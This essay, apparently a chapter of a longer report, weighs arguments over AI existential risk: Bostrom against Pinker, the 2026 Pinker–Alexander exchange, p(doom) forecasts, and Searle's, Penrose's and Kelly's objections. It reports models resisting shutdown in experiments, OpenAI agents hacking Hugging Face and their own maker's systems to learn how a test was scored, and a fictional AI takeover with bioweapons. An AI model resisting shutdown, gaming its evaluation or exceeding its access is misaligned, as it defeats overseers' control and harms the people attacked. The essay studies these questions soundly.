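Bostrom had already given the main reply in *Superintelligence*, published four years before Pinker's book. He wrote that a machine may understand that its makers meant something else and still act on the goal they gave it. A con man understands his victim's wishes in detail but doesn't try to fulfill them. People who use contraception may know why evolution made sex enjoyable, but knowing this doesn't make them want more children. Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals implies that a machine can understand an intention without sharing it.

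Bostrom imagined programmers who write down a goal and a machine that later becomes clever enough to understand what they meant. Developers of language models work in roughly the opposite order. They first train a model on huge amounts of text, which teaches it what people usually mean, and then reward it for answers that do what the user wanted. They can therefore use the model's understanding of human intentions when they start to shape its behavior, which makes Pinker's argument stronger than it looked in 2018. But developers can only reward answers that appear to do what the user wanted, so a capable model may learn to give answers that look right but aren't.

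The shutdown experiments described earlier are awkward for Pinker. Three leading models usually kept working on their math problems when a script was about to switch them off. Either they misunderstood their instructions, which means very capable systems still misread orders, or they understood and carried on, which means understanding an order was not enough to make them follow it. Pinker could correctly answer that clearer wording removed nearly all of the resistance, but the researchers wrote that wording after they had watched the models fail, and they could do so because the failure was harmless.

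### Can engineers learn from their mistakes in time?

Pinker expects most failures to be of this harmless or at least survivable kind. In *Enlightenment Now* he described AI as a technology like any other, which people develop in small steps, test before they use and keep adjusting for safety. He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, who later argued against him in the 2020 podcast. Civil engineers have no special field for bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Pinker thought safety would likewise be part of what people mean by AI.

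How reassuring this is depends on whether people survive the failures they learn from. Suppose a company releases ten generations of a system, and the first has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the company learns nothing, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it halves the risk with each generation, that chance falls to about 19%.

Learning removes most of the risk in this example, as Pinker would expect. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from the first generation, before the company has learned anything. If the disaster is a permanent loss of control, there will be no second attempt. The example also assumes that later systems are safer even though they are more capable, which is the point in dispute.

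Both sides could cite events from 2026. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. In September OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Finding a failure and then holding back a product is roughly what Pinker said engineers do. But Hugging Face discovered this failure, not OpenAI's engineers, and bridge builders don't usually learn of failures from the people harmed by them.

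### What do warnings do to the people who hear them?

In 2018, Pinker also objected to the warnings themselves. He thought that cognitive biases make people too ready to believe in disaster, that preparing for speculative threats diverts money and talent from dealing with real ones, and that a "drumbeat of doom" leaves people fatalistic, so they may see no reason to give anything up to protect the future.

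In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) replied that one can make a careful case for AI safety without relying on any cognitive bias. He shared the worry about resources but thought it begged the question, since whether AI safety deserves money depends on how serious the risk is. He also did not think a long history of failed prophecies was enough to dismiss every new one. He accepted that the risk was small, but still expected a reasonable person who knew the case to want at least modest spending on AI safety.

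This is a good reply to the argument about money, but attention is scarcer and harder to divide. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, lists nuclear war, terrorism, fascism, financial collapse, climate change and pandemics as dangers that talk of AI has pushed aside. He thinks the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching because they are busy with something else. He could be right whether the risk from AI is large or small, so his point is a reason to watch the other dangers but doesn't make AI less dangerous.

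As evidence of fatalism, Pinker cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey shows that the two attitudes go together, but it doesn't show that warnings cause either, and it wasn't about AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives a lighter example of fatalism by asking why anyone should pay into a pension under such odds, though a 10% chance of extinction still leaves a 90% chance of needing one.

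The behavior of the most worried people also counts against the fatalism argument. Jacob Coxon, who expected the worst, resigned and tried to warn the public. People who fear a catastrophe and think they can prevent it tend to campaign. Pinker's worry applies better to people who hear only that the end is coming and don't know what they could do about it.

By 2023 he was also criticizing how proponents reason. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that discussions of AI extinction had lost touch with psychology, evolutionary biology, real AI and the history of technology. He said participants start from a couple of assumptions and then build a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". He blamed a habit they shared with parts of two overlapping movements: rationalists, who try to reason without bias,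 and effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good. Scott Alexander is one of the best-known writers associated with both.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. On September 20, 2026, he posted on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should publicly defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered a debate anywhere, at any time. In another post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

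Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), comparing the challenge to a duel and saying he would fire his pistol into the ground. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport that reduces a complicated subject to two sides and rewards put-downs. He had taken part in only one, when he and the writer Matt Ridley debated Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not think anyone had learned much. He liked Alexander's enthusiasm for betting, but thought people should bet on predictions they can check rather than on which speaker an audience will prefer.

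Pinker apologized for any unintended offense and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He did not withdraw his judgment that most doom scenarios, including the paperclip maximizer, are "preposterous". He thought Alexander had mistaken an attack on an idea for an attack on a person.

The letter also contained four arguments and some concessions. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Decoder, gives the main points. Pinker repeated his older objections about the wish to dominate and the machine with a single goal. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. IT之家 notes the irony that many of the people driving this race come from the circles that had warned about it.

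Pinker listed bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints as the dangers he takes seriously. He argued that stories of doom don't help with any of these, but careful safety engineering does if it rests on independent oversight, accountability and human control.

Pinker's admission about the companies weakens his argument more than his admission about the models does. His 2018 case relied on engineers who test a system thoroughly before they give it any power. If the leading companies release products recklessly, those engineers are not in charge, or their employers are not listening to them. Pinker can still say that society should make the companies behave like bridge builders. But *Enlightenment Now* described how engineers already behave, and most people who worry about extinction would agree with a recommendation that companies behave that way.

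Alexander replied on his blog. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one for another reason. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and joked that he had proposed a debate because California law does not allow him to challenge anyone to a duel. He wanted to read the writing back to Pinker on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. But he felt obliged to address the four arguments first.

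Alexander began with Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, an argument about premise 1. Part of his answer was about Pinker's record of predictions about AI. In 2022 both men had taken part in an email discussion about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalled that Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one case, it wrongly answered a question about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. By Alexander's account, he predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. Pinker wrote in 2023 that he doubted the technology would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could already add two and one, and later models solved much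 harder problems.

Pinker's bad forecast about language models does not refute his views on takeover, and he had already admitted the error in his September letter. But the forecast does suggest some caution about his confidence, because he mistook one model's failures in one year for evidence of a lasting limit.

On November 23 Pinker published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), and used Alexander's taunt as the heading of its first part. The essay opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, an AI called Consensus-1 cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The Dow Jones index passes one million, about twenty times its value when Pinker was writing. In mid-2030 the AI finds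 people too much of an impediment, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker took his title from a cheerful song about nuclear war by the satirist Tom Lehrer, and in the subtitle he distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

Quoting the story at length makes it sound absurd, which was presumably Pinker's aim. Detailed stories tend to seem likelier than they are, because every added detail also has to come true, so nobody should expect exactly a dozen weapons followed by drones. But the chance of extinction includes every way it could happen, so a reader can find this version far-fetched and still worry about extinction. *AI 2027* has another ending, in which people slow down and keep control of the machines.

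Four days later Pinker went on the podcast of his old ally Michael Shermer. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced the episode by asking, among other things, where such precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from.

### Which complaints bear on the risk?

Much of the exchange was about manners, so readers could form a firm opinion of both men without learning more about whether AI is dangerous. Each man's complaint has some merit. Pinker said that he had never called Alexander names, and nothing in the exchange contradicts him. Yet his alpha-male argument was about the people who fear AI, and in his 2023 statement he said that effective altruists had "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to planning for trillions of digital minds. Someone in the group he was describing could reasonably take these remarks personally.

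The podcasters Liron Shapira and Robert Wright devoted a segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* to whether Pinker owed Alexander a debate, which is partly a question of manners. Refusing to debate doesn't show whether an argument is sound, and Pinker did answer in writing, at greater length than a live debate would have allowed.

Alexander and Pinker have fewer disagreements of fact: how far AI can improve, whether a capable system would seek power, and whether safeguards will keep up with it. They agree that language models went further than Pinker expected. They could in principle settle some of their factual disagreements by making predictions and waiting, but they could not settle the number at the start of Pinker's essay that way.

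### What would make a probability of doom meaningful?

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Pinker gives Alexander's as somewhere between one in five and one in three, and remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The two figures come from different blog posts, one in three from 2023 and one in five from June 2026, so they are better read as a change of mind than as a range. Alexander became less pessimistic over three years in which AI advanced faster than Pinker had thought likely. The figures alone don't explain why, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of them.

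Pinker also objects that Alexander has set no date for extinction. He then points out that 2027, which the *AI 2027* team had called its "modal", or single most likely, year, was only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because in the story AI overtakes human researchers in 2027 and the killing comes in 2030. The most likely year also need not be very likely. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He called the speed at which AI might improve itself one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and left some probability that he was wrong about everything.

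Other people's estimates vary even more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania discusses a December 2024 survey of researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He wrote that outsiders can normally trust a consensus of experts, but that these experts do not agree on anything. The forecasts below, which come from both people and systems, cover quite different events and dates.

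| Forecaster | Event | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | AI causes human extinction | No date | 20% to 33% | Pinker |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | Harford |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| Superforecasters | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% | The Irish Times |
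| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% | Harford |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% | Harford |

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book about forecasting, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and that what people want affects what they predict. She suspects that the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, are closer to the truth, but takes the spread of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless".

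In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against basing policy on these probabilities. They point out that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, because a probability alone is no reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of numerical forecasts in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. But governments that act on a number have to justify it to the citizens who bear the consequences, and nobody has a tested method for estimating the probability of AI extinction.

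People ordinarily justify a probability with past cases, accepted theory, or a forecaster's track record. An insurer can count how many similar houses burned down last year. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. A weather forecaster can show that it rained on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. AI extinction has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so p(doom) would have to rest on a forecaster's judgment, and we need a track record to know whether to trust that judgment.

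Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, builds such a record by having forecasters name an event that everyone can recognize, set a deadline, and wait to see whether it happens. As Harford points out, the method works badly for human extinction. People also easily lose the original deadline when they repeat a figure. Hubinger gave his 10% for "within the next decade", but The Irish Times reported it with a deadline of 2030, apparently combining his number with Coxon's date.

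Even with a clear deadline, we would learn little about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction by 2040, another gives 2%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival an 80% chance and the second gave it 98%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favor the second by odds of 98 to 80, or only about 55%. If the forecasters had instead disagreed in the same way about ten smaller, unrelated events, and none had happened, confidence in the second would rise to about 88%.

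This is why forecasts of lesser disasters are useful. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause harms of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. A good record on these would be a better reason to trust a forecaster than confidence or fame, though it might not carry over to very large disasters, especially if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

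A meaningful estimate also needs a stated assumption about what people will do in the meantime. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some low estimates probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. Anyone who cites such an estimate as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood it. Giving two figures, one with strong regulation and one without it, would be clearer.

Pinker's complaint about chains of assumptions can also be put in numbers. Suppose someone can say only that each of the five premises has a probability between 50% and 90%. Multiplying the low values together gives about 3%, and multiplying the high values gives about 59%. Modest uncertainty about each premise produces much more uncertainty about the conclusion, so Pinker is right to distrust anyone who offers a precise figure. But the same arithmetic doesn't support calling the danger preposterous, because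 the range in this example is wide and even its low end is alarming.

Geoffrey Hinton has taken about the only comfortable position on this. According to Harford, he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

### What both accept

Pinker and Alexander both expect humanity to survive. Alexander's gloomier estimate still leaves a two-in-three chance that AI does not wipe us out, and he has coauthored a scenario with a happy ending. Neither thinks a live debate would show who is right. Both want people to work on AI safety and want some check on AI companies. Pinker favors independent oversight and legal or professional accountability, while Alexander, according to IT之家, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

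Pinker and Alexander also both worry about AI agents that act without proper constraints. Most loss-of-control scenarios begin with such an agent, so Pinker accepts the first step of a scenario he calls preposterous. He thinks careful engineering and human control can deal with the danger, while Alexander thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that AI will kill everyone.

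## Must a machine be conscious, or understand anything, to be dangerous?

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, who died in 2025, thought that computers aren't intelligent and have no real desires, so they can't decide to turn on us. People often combine this objection with a different one, that machines understand nothing and will therefore stay limited. But someone can believe that computers will never have an inner life and still expect them to outwit us. The prediction that machines will stay limited can be proved wrong by what they go on to do.

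Consciousness, understanding and capability are different things. Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. Understanding is grasping what something means, and capability is what a system can do. A pocket calculator, for example, can do long division without feeling anything.

### The Chinese room

Searle based his case on a thought experiment in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. The paper distinguishes weak AI, which uses computers as a tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind.

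Searle set out to refute strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. Someone outside passes in a question in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against his rules, copies out other shapes and passes them back. His answers are so good that Chinese speakers think he knows the language, yet he has no idea what the conversation is about. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to understand anything.

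The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language though no single neuron in their brain does. In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, standing in an open field. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Almond suggested that the man's head might now contain a second mind, which could even favor a different political party when asked in Chinese, but Searle called this a desperate maneuver.

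The argument became famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting it. Pinker found the online discussion of it so pervasive in the 1990s that he left all internet discussion lists. The subtitle of his November 2026 essay lists consciousness among its themes, but his argument that intelligence brings no wish to dominate doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

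Searle's point still applies to modern AI, even though nobody writes a rule book for a language model. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, an interview by Yascha Mounk, Wright notes that the researchers who wanted to build AI from formal rules lost out. He thinks language models perform the core functions of the human mind. But a trained model still runs as a very long series of calculations, which Searle's man could in principle do by hand, over many centuries, without learning any Chinese.

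### Searle's review of Bostrom

In October 2014 The New York Review of Books published "What Your Computer Can't Know", in which Searle reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. His argument against an AI uprising has five steps:

1. A machine computes only in the eyes of an observer. When a person adds 2 and 2, the addition is real whatever anyone else thinks. A calculator just passes through electrical states, which count as addition because a conscious person interprets them that way.
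2. Without consciousness, a machine has no intelligence, beliefs or desires of its own.
3. A program that simulates a brain would not be conscious. Engineers would have to duplicate whatever it is in a brain that causes consciousness, and nobody knows how.
4. A superintelligence that set out to destroy us would need a real malicious motive.
5. Computers have no such motives, so there is no real danger that they will rise up and kill us "all by themselves".

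The first step relies on Searle's earlier idea that some things, such as money but not mountains, exist only because people treat them in a certain way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) treats the point about calculators as a quibble over words, because if a machine can argue with us about whether it is intelligent, it hardly matters what we call the activity in its circuits. Floridi replied in The New York Review of Books that many facts are partly objective and partly dependent on the observer. Sand is never food, for example, but whether other substances are food depends on the animal as well as the substance.

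Searle's third step is easier to accept for consciousness than for planning. He told Almond that a perfect computer simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza, and that nobody needs an umbrella when a computer simulates a storm. But a simulated chess player wins real games, and a program that simulates a burglar planning a break-in produces a plan that someone could use. Planning is different from digestion because its product is information, which a computer can produce without duplicating a brain.

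Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar, raised a related difficulty in The Hedgehog Review (2014). Searle thought an artificial heart was a real heart of sorts because it really pumps blood. O'Gorman pointed out that an artificial heart may not skip a beat in a moment of terror, so it duplicates only some of what a heart does. People who fear AI are likewise worried about one thing brains do, working out how to get results.

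### Does a dangerous machine need real desires?

The argument fails at its fourth step. Searle wrote of malice that "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real", which may well be true. But premise 3, instrumental convergence, doesn't involve malice, and Bostrom had explicitly left consciousness out of his definition of superintelligence. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, quotes a footnote of Bostrom's that Searle didn't mention. In it, Bostrom disagreed with Searle about whether machines could have "true intentionality" but called the question irrelevant to his book.

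Stuart Russell replied to skeptics that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". The philosopher David Chalmers had similarly argued in 2010 that a system that produced superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The standard example is a chess program, which scores positions, looks ahead through possible moves and chooses the one that leads to the best score it can expect. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes how such a program tunes its scoring by playing many fast games against itself. It may start putting both rooks on a particular file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this tendency a "z-desire", after the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but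 has no experiences. A program with only a z-desire to win can still beat its opponent.

Searle denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had played chess, because it wasn't conscious of doing so. We can accept this and still describe what it did. A system steers toward an outcome if it keeps reaching it from different starting points and despite different obstacles. For example, when an opponent blocks one attack, a chess program finds another.

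Peter Levine, a Tufts professor who sided with Searle, wrote in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs. This comparison overlooks that a computer, unlike a table, can search for another way to reach a goal when its first attempt fails.

Searle's concessions also weaken the fourth step. He wrote that if a computer can fly airplanes and win at chess, nobody needs to care whether it is conscious. He could also easily imagine someone programming robots to kill every human in sight. Such robots would have no desires either, so a machine doesn't need desires to kill people. The remaining question is whether developers could give a machine dangerous goals by accident, which doesn't depend on consciousness.

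As an example of harm without malice, MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when faulty code in its software made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes. The case shows that software can do great damage nobody intended, but the program wasn't pursuing a goal that put it in conflict with the firm's staff.

### What Searle could answer

Searle could stress the words "all by themselves" and argue that if a machine kills people because its designers gave it a bad goal, the designers are to blame, and the deaths are an industrial accident rather than an uprising. He would be right about the blame, but the argument for AI existential risk doesn't require the machine to be at fault. Premise 4, the alignment problem, is about this kind of accident.

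He could also appeal to the scholar Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, who defended the review in *What your computer still can't know*, arguing that a computer can't produce information of consequence unless someone observes its output. That may be true of meaning, but a computer connected to other machines can send them instructions that take effect without anyone reading them.

A better answer would rely on Searle's remark to Almond that a machine with no mental life could in principle behave exactly like a human being, but might be impossible to build in practice. He thought animals need consciousness to feed, fight, flee and mate. If surviving in an unpredictable world takes consciousness, a machine without it would do badly against determined human opponents. MIRI conceded that nobody can rule this out.

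But Searle also believed that people might one day build conscious machines. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied thinking that a computer couldn't be conscious just because it had transistors instead of neurons. He thought it needed the right causal powers. So even if a machine had to be conscious to be dangerous, someone might build one, perhaps without knowing it. That machine would have the real motives that Searle thought were missing.

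The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a recent version of his objection. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The essay replies that it "matters predictively" whether an AI becomes conscious and really wants things.

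This is a fair challenge to the chess example. Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it only chooses moves on the board and will never try to win by other means, such as cutting the power to its opponent's computer. Chess therefore shows that a system can steer toward a goal without consciousness, but not that it will do so outside its assigned task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are better evidence, because they went outside their test to learn how it was scored. Unless those agents were conscious, which few people believe, a system can pursue a goal well beyond its assigned task without feeling anything.

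### The prediction that machines will stay limited

The objection about understanding is older than computers. As *Computers Are Probably Not Conscious, But Nobody Knows Why* recounts, René Descartes accepted in the seventeenth century that machines might outperform people at some tasks. But he called reason a "universal instrument" and predicted that machines would inevitably fail at other tasks, because no machine could have enough parts to deal with everything life brings.

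Several famous thinkers have given newer reasons for the same expectation. They dispute premise 1, that AI may exceed humans at the tasks that confer power, but they disagree with each other about what machines lack.

| Thinker | What machines lack | Does this limit what they can do? |
|---|---|---|
| John Searle | Consciousness, and with it meaning and desire | Not in principle |
| Roger Penrose | Insight that no computation can produce | Yes, for every ordinary computer |
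| Noam Chomsky and co-authors | The ability to explain and to rule things out | Yes, for language models |
| Michio Kaku | Anything original to say | Yes, for chatbots |
| David Deutsch | The creativity to invent explanations | Yes, until someone works out how creativity functions |

Penrose, a mathematician and Nobel Prize-winning physicist, based his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose F is any computer program that proves statements about whole numbers, can do ordinary arithmetic, and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write a statement about numbers, G, that amounts to "F never proves G".

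If F proved G, it could also check the proof and so prove that it had proved G. That would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove G, and because it can't, we can see that G is true. Since F could be any such program, Penrose concluded that human mathematicians can see things no program can, and that their brains must use physical processes no computer can imitate.

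The argument's weak point is its assumption that F is consistent. We have shown only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that much itself. To conclude that G is true, we have to know that F is consistent. We can reasonably claim to know this about a simple textbook system, but a program that captured everything a mathematician can work out would be vast, and we would have no easy way to check it. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that imitated them perfectly might be inconsistent. Alan Turing had noted in 1950 that nobody had proved human minds to be free of the limits Gödel found in machines.

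Even if Penrose were right, the limit might not make machines safe. Breaking into a computer or designing a virus doesn't require proving G. He would need to show that those tasks also require the same special insight.

In March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *The New York Times*, with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, that language models can describe and predict but can't explain. They said a model might predict that an apple will fall when you open your hand, but to explain why, it would have to grasp what could and couldn't happen. They expected such systems to misread sentences like "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. Language models now interpret that sentence correctly. The general claim is harder to test, because even when a model writes an explanation, a critic can deny that it understands anything.

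Kaku, a physicist who popularizes science on television, told CNN in 2023 that chatbots were glorified tape recorders that splice together pieces of human writing from the web. Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the laws of physics guarantee that a computer can do whatever a brain can. He thought the obstacle to AI was that no one understands how people create new explanations, so faster machines and more data would not be enough. Unlike Penrose, he expected a program to succeed eventually.

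### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a fair test of these predictions because it was Penrose's own example of insight, and a proof is a kind of explanation that other people can check. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the systems couldn't have recalled the answers. The contest's official coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, but OpenAI's result is less independent because the graders were former medalists OpenAI had recruited.

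Claims that AI has solved open mathematical problems need more care. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, explained that he had called those ten open only because he didn't know of a solution. The model had found published papers that he had missed. This was useful, but a system that could only retrieve existing work might have done it.

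In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for another problem on Bloom's list, number 728. They wrote the final version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own. He knew of no earlier solution, though people had proved similar results by similar methods. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what Erdős meant, which people had to reconstruct in this case.

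Harder results have followed, but even this one is difficult to reconcile with Kaku's description, because a machine that only replays recordings can't produce a valid proof that nobody has recorded. The result doesn't refute Penrose's theory of the brain, since he could say that the system found the proof without insight. But that would mean machines can do at least some original mathematics without insight.

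*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* argues, against Searle, that some behavior is too complex for anything to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. On this view, a machine that does original mathematics has some kind of understanding, whereas on Searle's view it does the mathematics without any. Neither view supports critics who hoped that a lack of understanding would keep machines weak.

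In 2014, Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think, but wrote that they outperform us at more and more tasks despite being "no cleverer than a toaster". He attributed their success partly to people, who have been rebuilding the world to suit computers.

Deutsch and Chomsky can still fall back on a good argument, that an AI system may be less capable in politics or war than its success in mathematics suggests. A program can check a proof in seconds, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Nobody can do this with a coup or a plan to deceive a government, where feedback is slow and a mistake may give the plan away. Landgrebe and Smith go much further and argue that it is mathematically impossible for machines to emulate the human mind. But a machine can beat people without emulating their minds, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry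 Kasparov at chess in 1997.

### Brittle skills and borrowed words

Two of the critics' doubts remain strong. One is about robustness, or whether a system's skill holds up in unfamiliar situations. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human in normal play. But in 2023 an amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat it in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that researchers had found with a computer. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a plan that a human player would probably have noticed. KataGo had learned to win almost every normal game without fully understanding something basic about Go.

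A machine trying to take over would face people searching for weaknesses of this kind, and it might get only one chance. But brittleness also makes safety harder to test. If a program can play millions of good games and still have such a weakness, a model can pass thousands of safety tests and still behave badly in a situation nobody tested.

The other doubt is whether a system's statements about itself are good evidence. Searle remarked to Almond that he could program his computer to shout "I think therefore I am", which would prove nothing. A language model can likewise produce a plea not to be switched off whether or not it has any tendency to resist. For the same reason, a model's assurance that it would never harm anyone is weak evidence that it is safe. O'Gorman thought in 2014 that treating computers as if they had beliefs and desires was a greater danger than truly intelligent machines.

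In a story Almond told Searle, a lonely computer scientist called Elizabeth meets "Alan" in an internet chat room. Alan says he is a program on a university supercomputer, and he comforts her after a loss. When she visits the university, she finds that Alan is a student named Fred, who made him up and thinks it's funny. Searle took the story as proof that the right behavior doesn't imply a mind. But Fred does have a mind, and Elizabeth still couldn't tell from Alan's kind words how Fred would treat her.

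To find out what a system will do, researchers have to change its situation and watch, as the Google DeepMind team did when it reworded the shutdown instructions.

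## Is intelligence one quantity that can rise far above the human level?

Penrose, Chomsky and Deutsch each thought machines lacked something specific. Other critics object to the concept of intelligence behind the warnings. Steven Pinker put this objection first in his September 2026 letter to Scott Alexander. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker says that people who tell stories of doom treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine.

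The objection combines three claims:

- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.
- Intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a machine cannot make itself vastly cleverer on its own.
- The world is so complex that extra intelligence soon stops helping anyone predict or control it.

All three objections are to premise 1, that AI may come to exceed humans at the tasks that confer power, but they are independent of each other. Someone could think intelligence has many dimensions and still expect machines to do well on all of them, or think it is a single quantity and still expect real-world obstacles to limit what a more intelligent machine can do.

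### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

The technology journalist Kevin Kelly made the best-known case against a single scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He names eight animals, including an octopus and a gorilla, and points out that nobody has evidence for ranking them on one scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks every mind is a bundle of different skills, and that human minds sit in a corner of the space of possible minds.

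Kelly also thinks engineers always face tradeoffs. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs but none of them very well. Machines as a group have long outdone people at speed, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He therefore expects hundreds of specialized artificial minds that differ from ours but don't rank above them.

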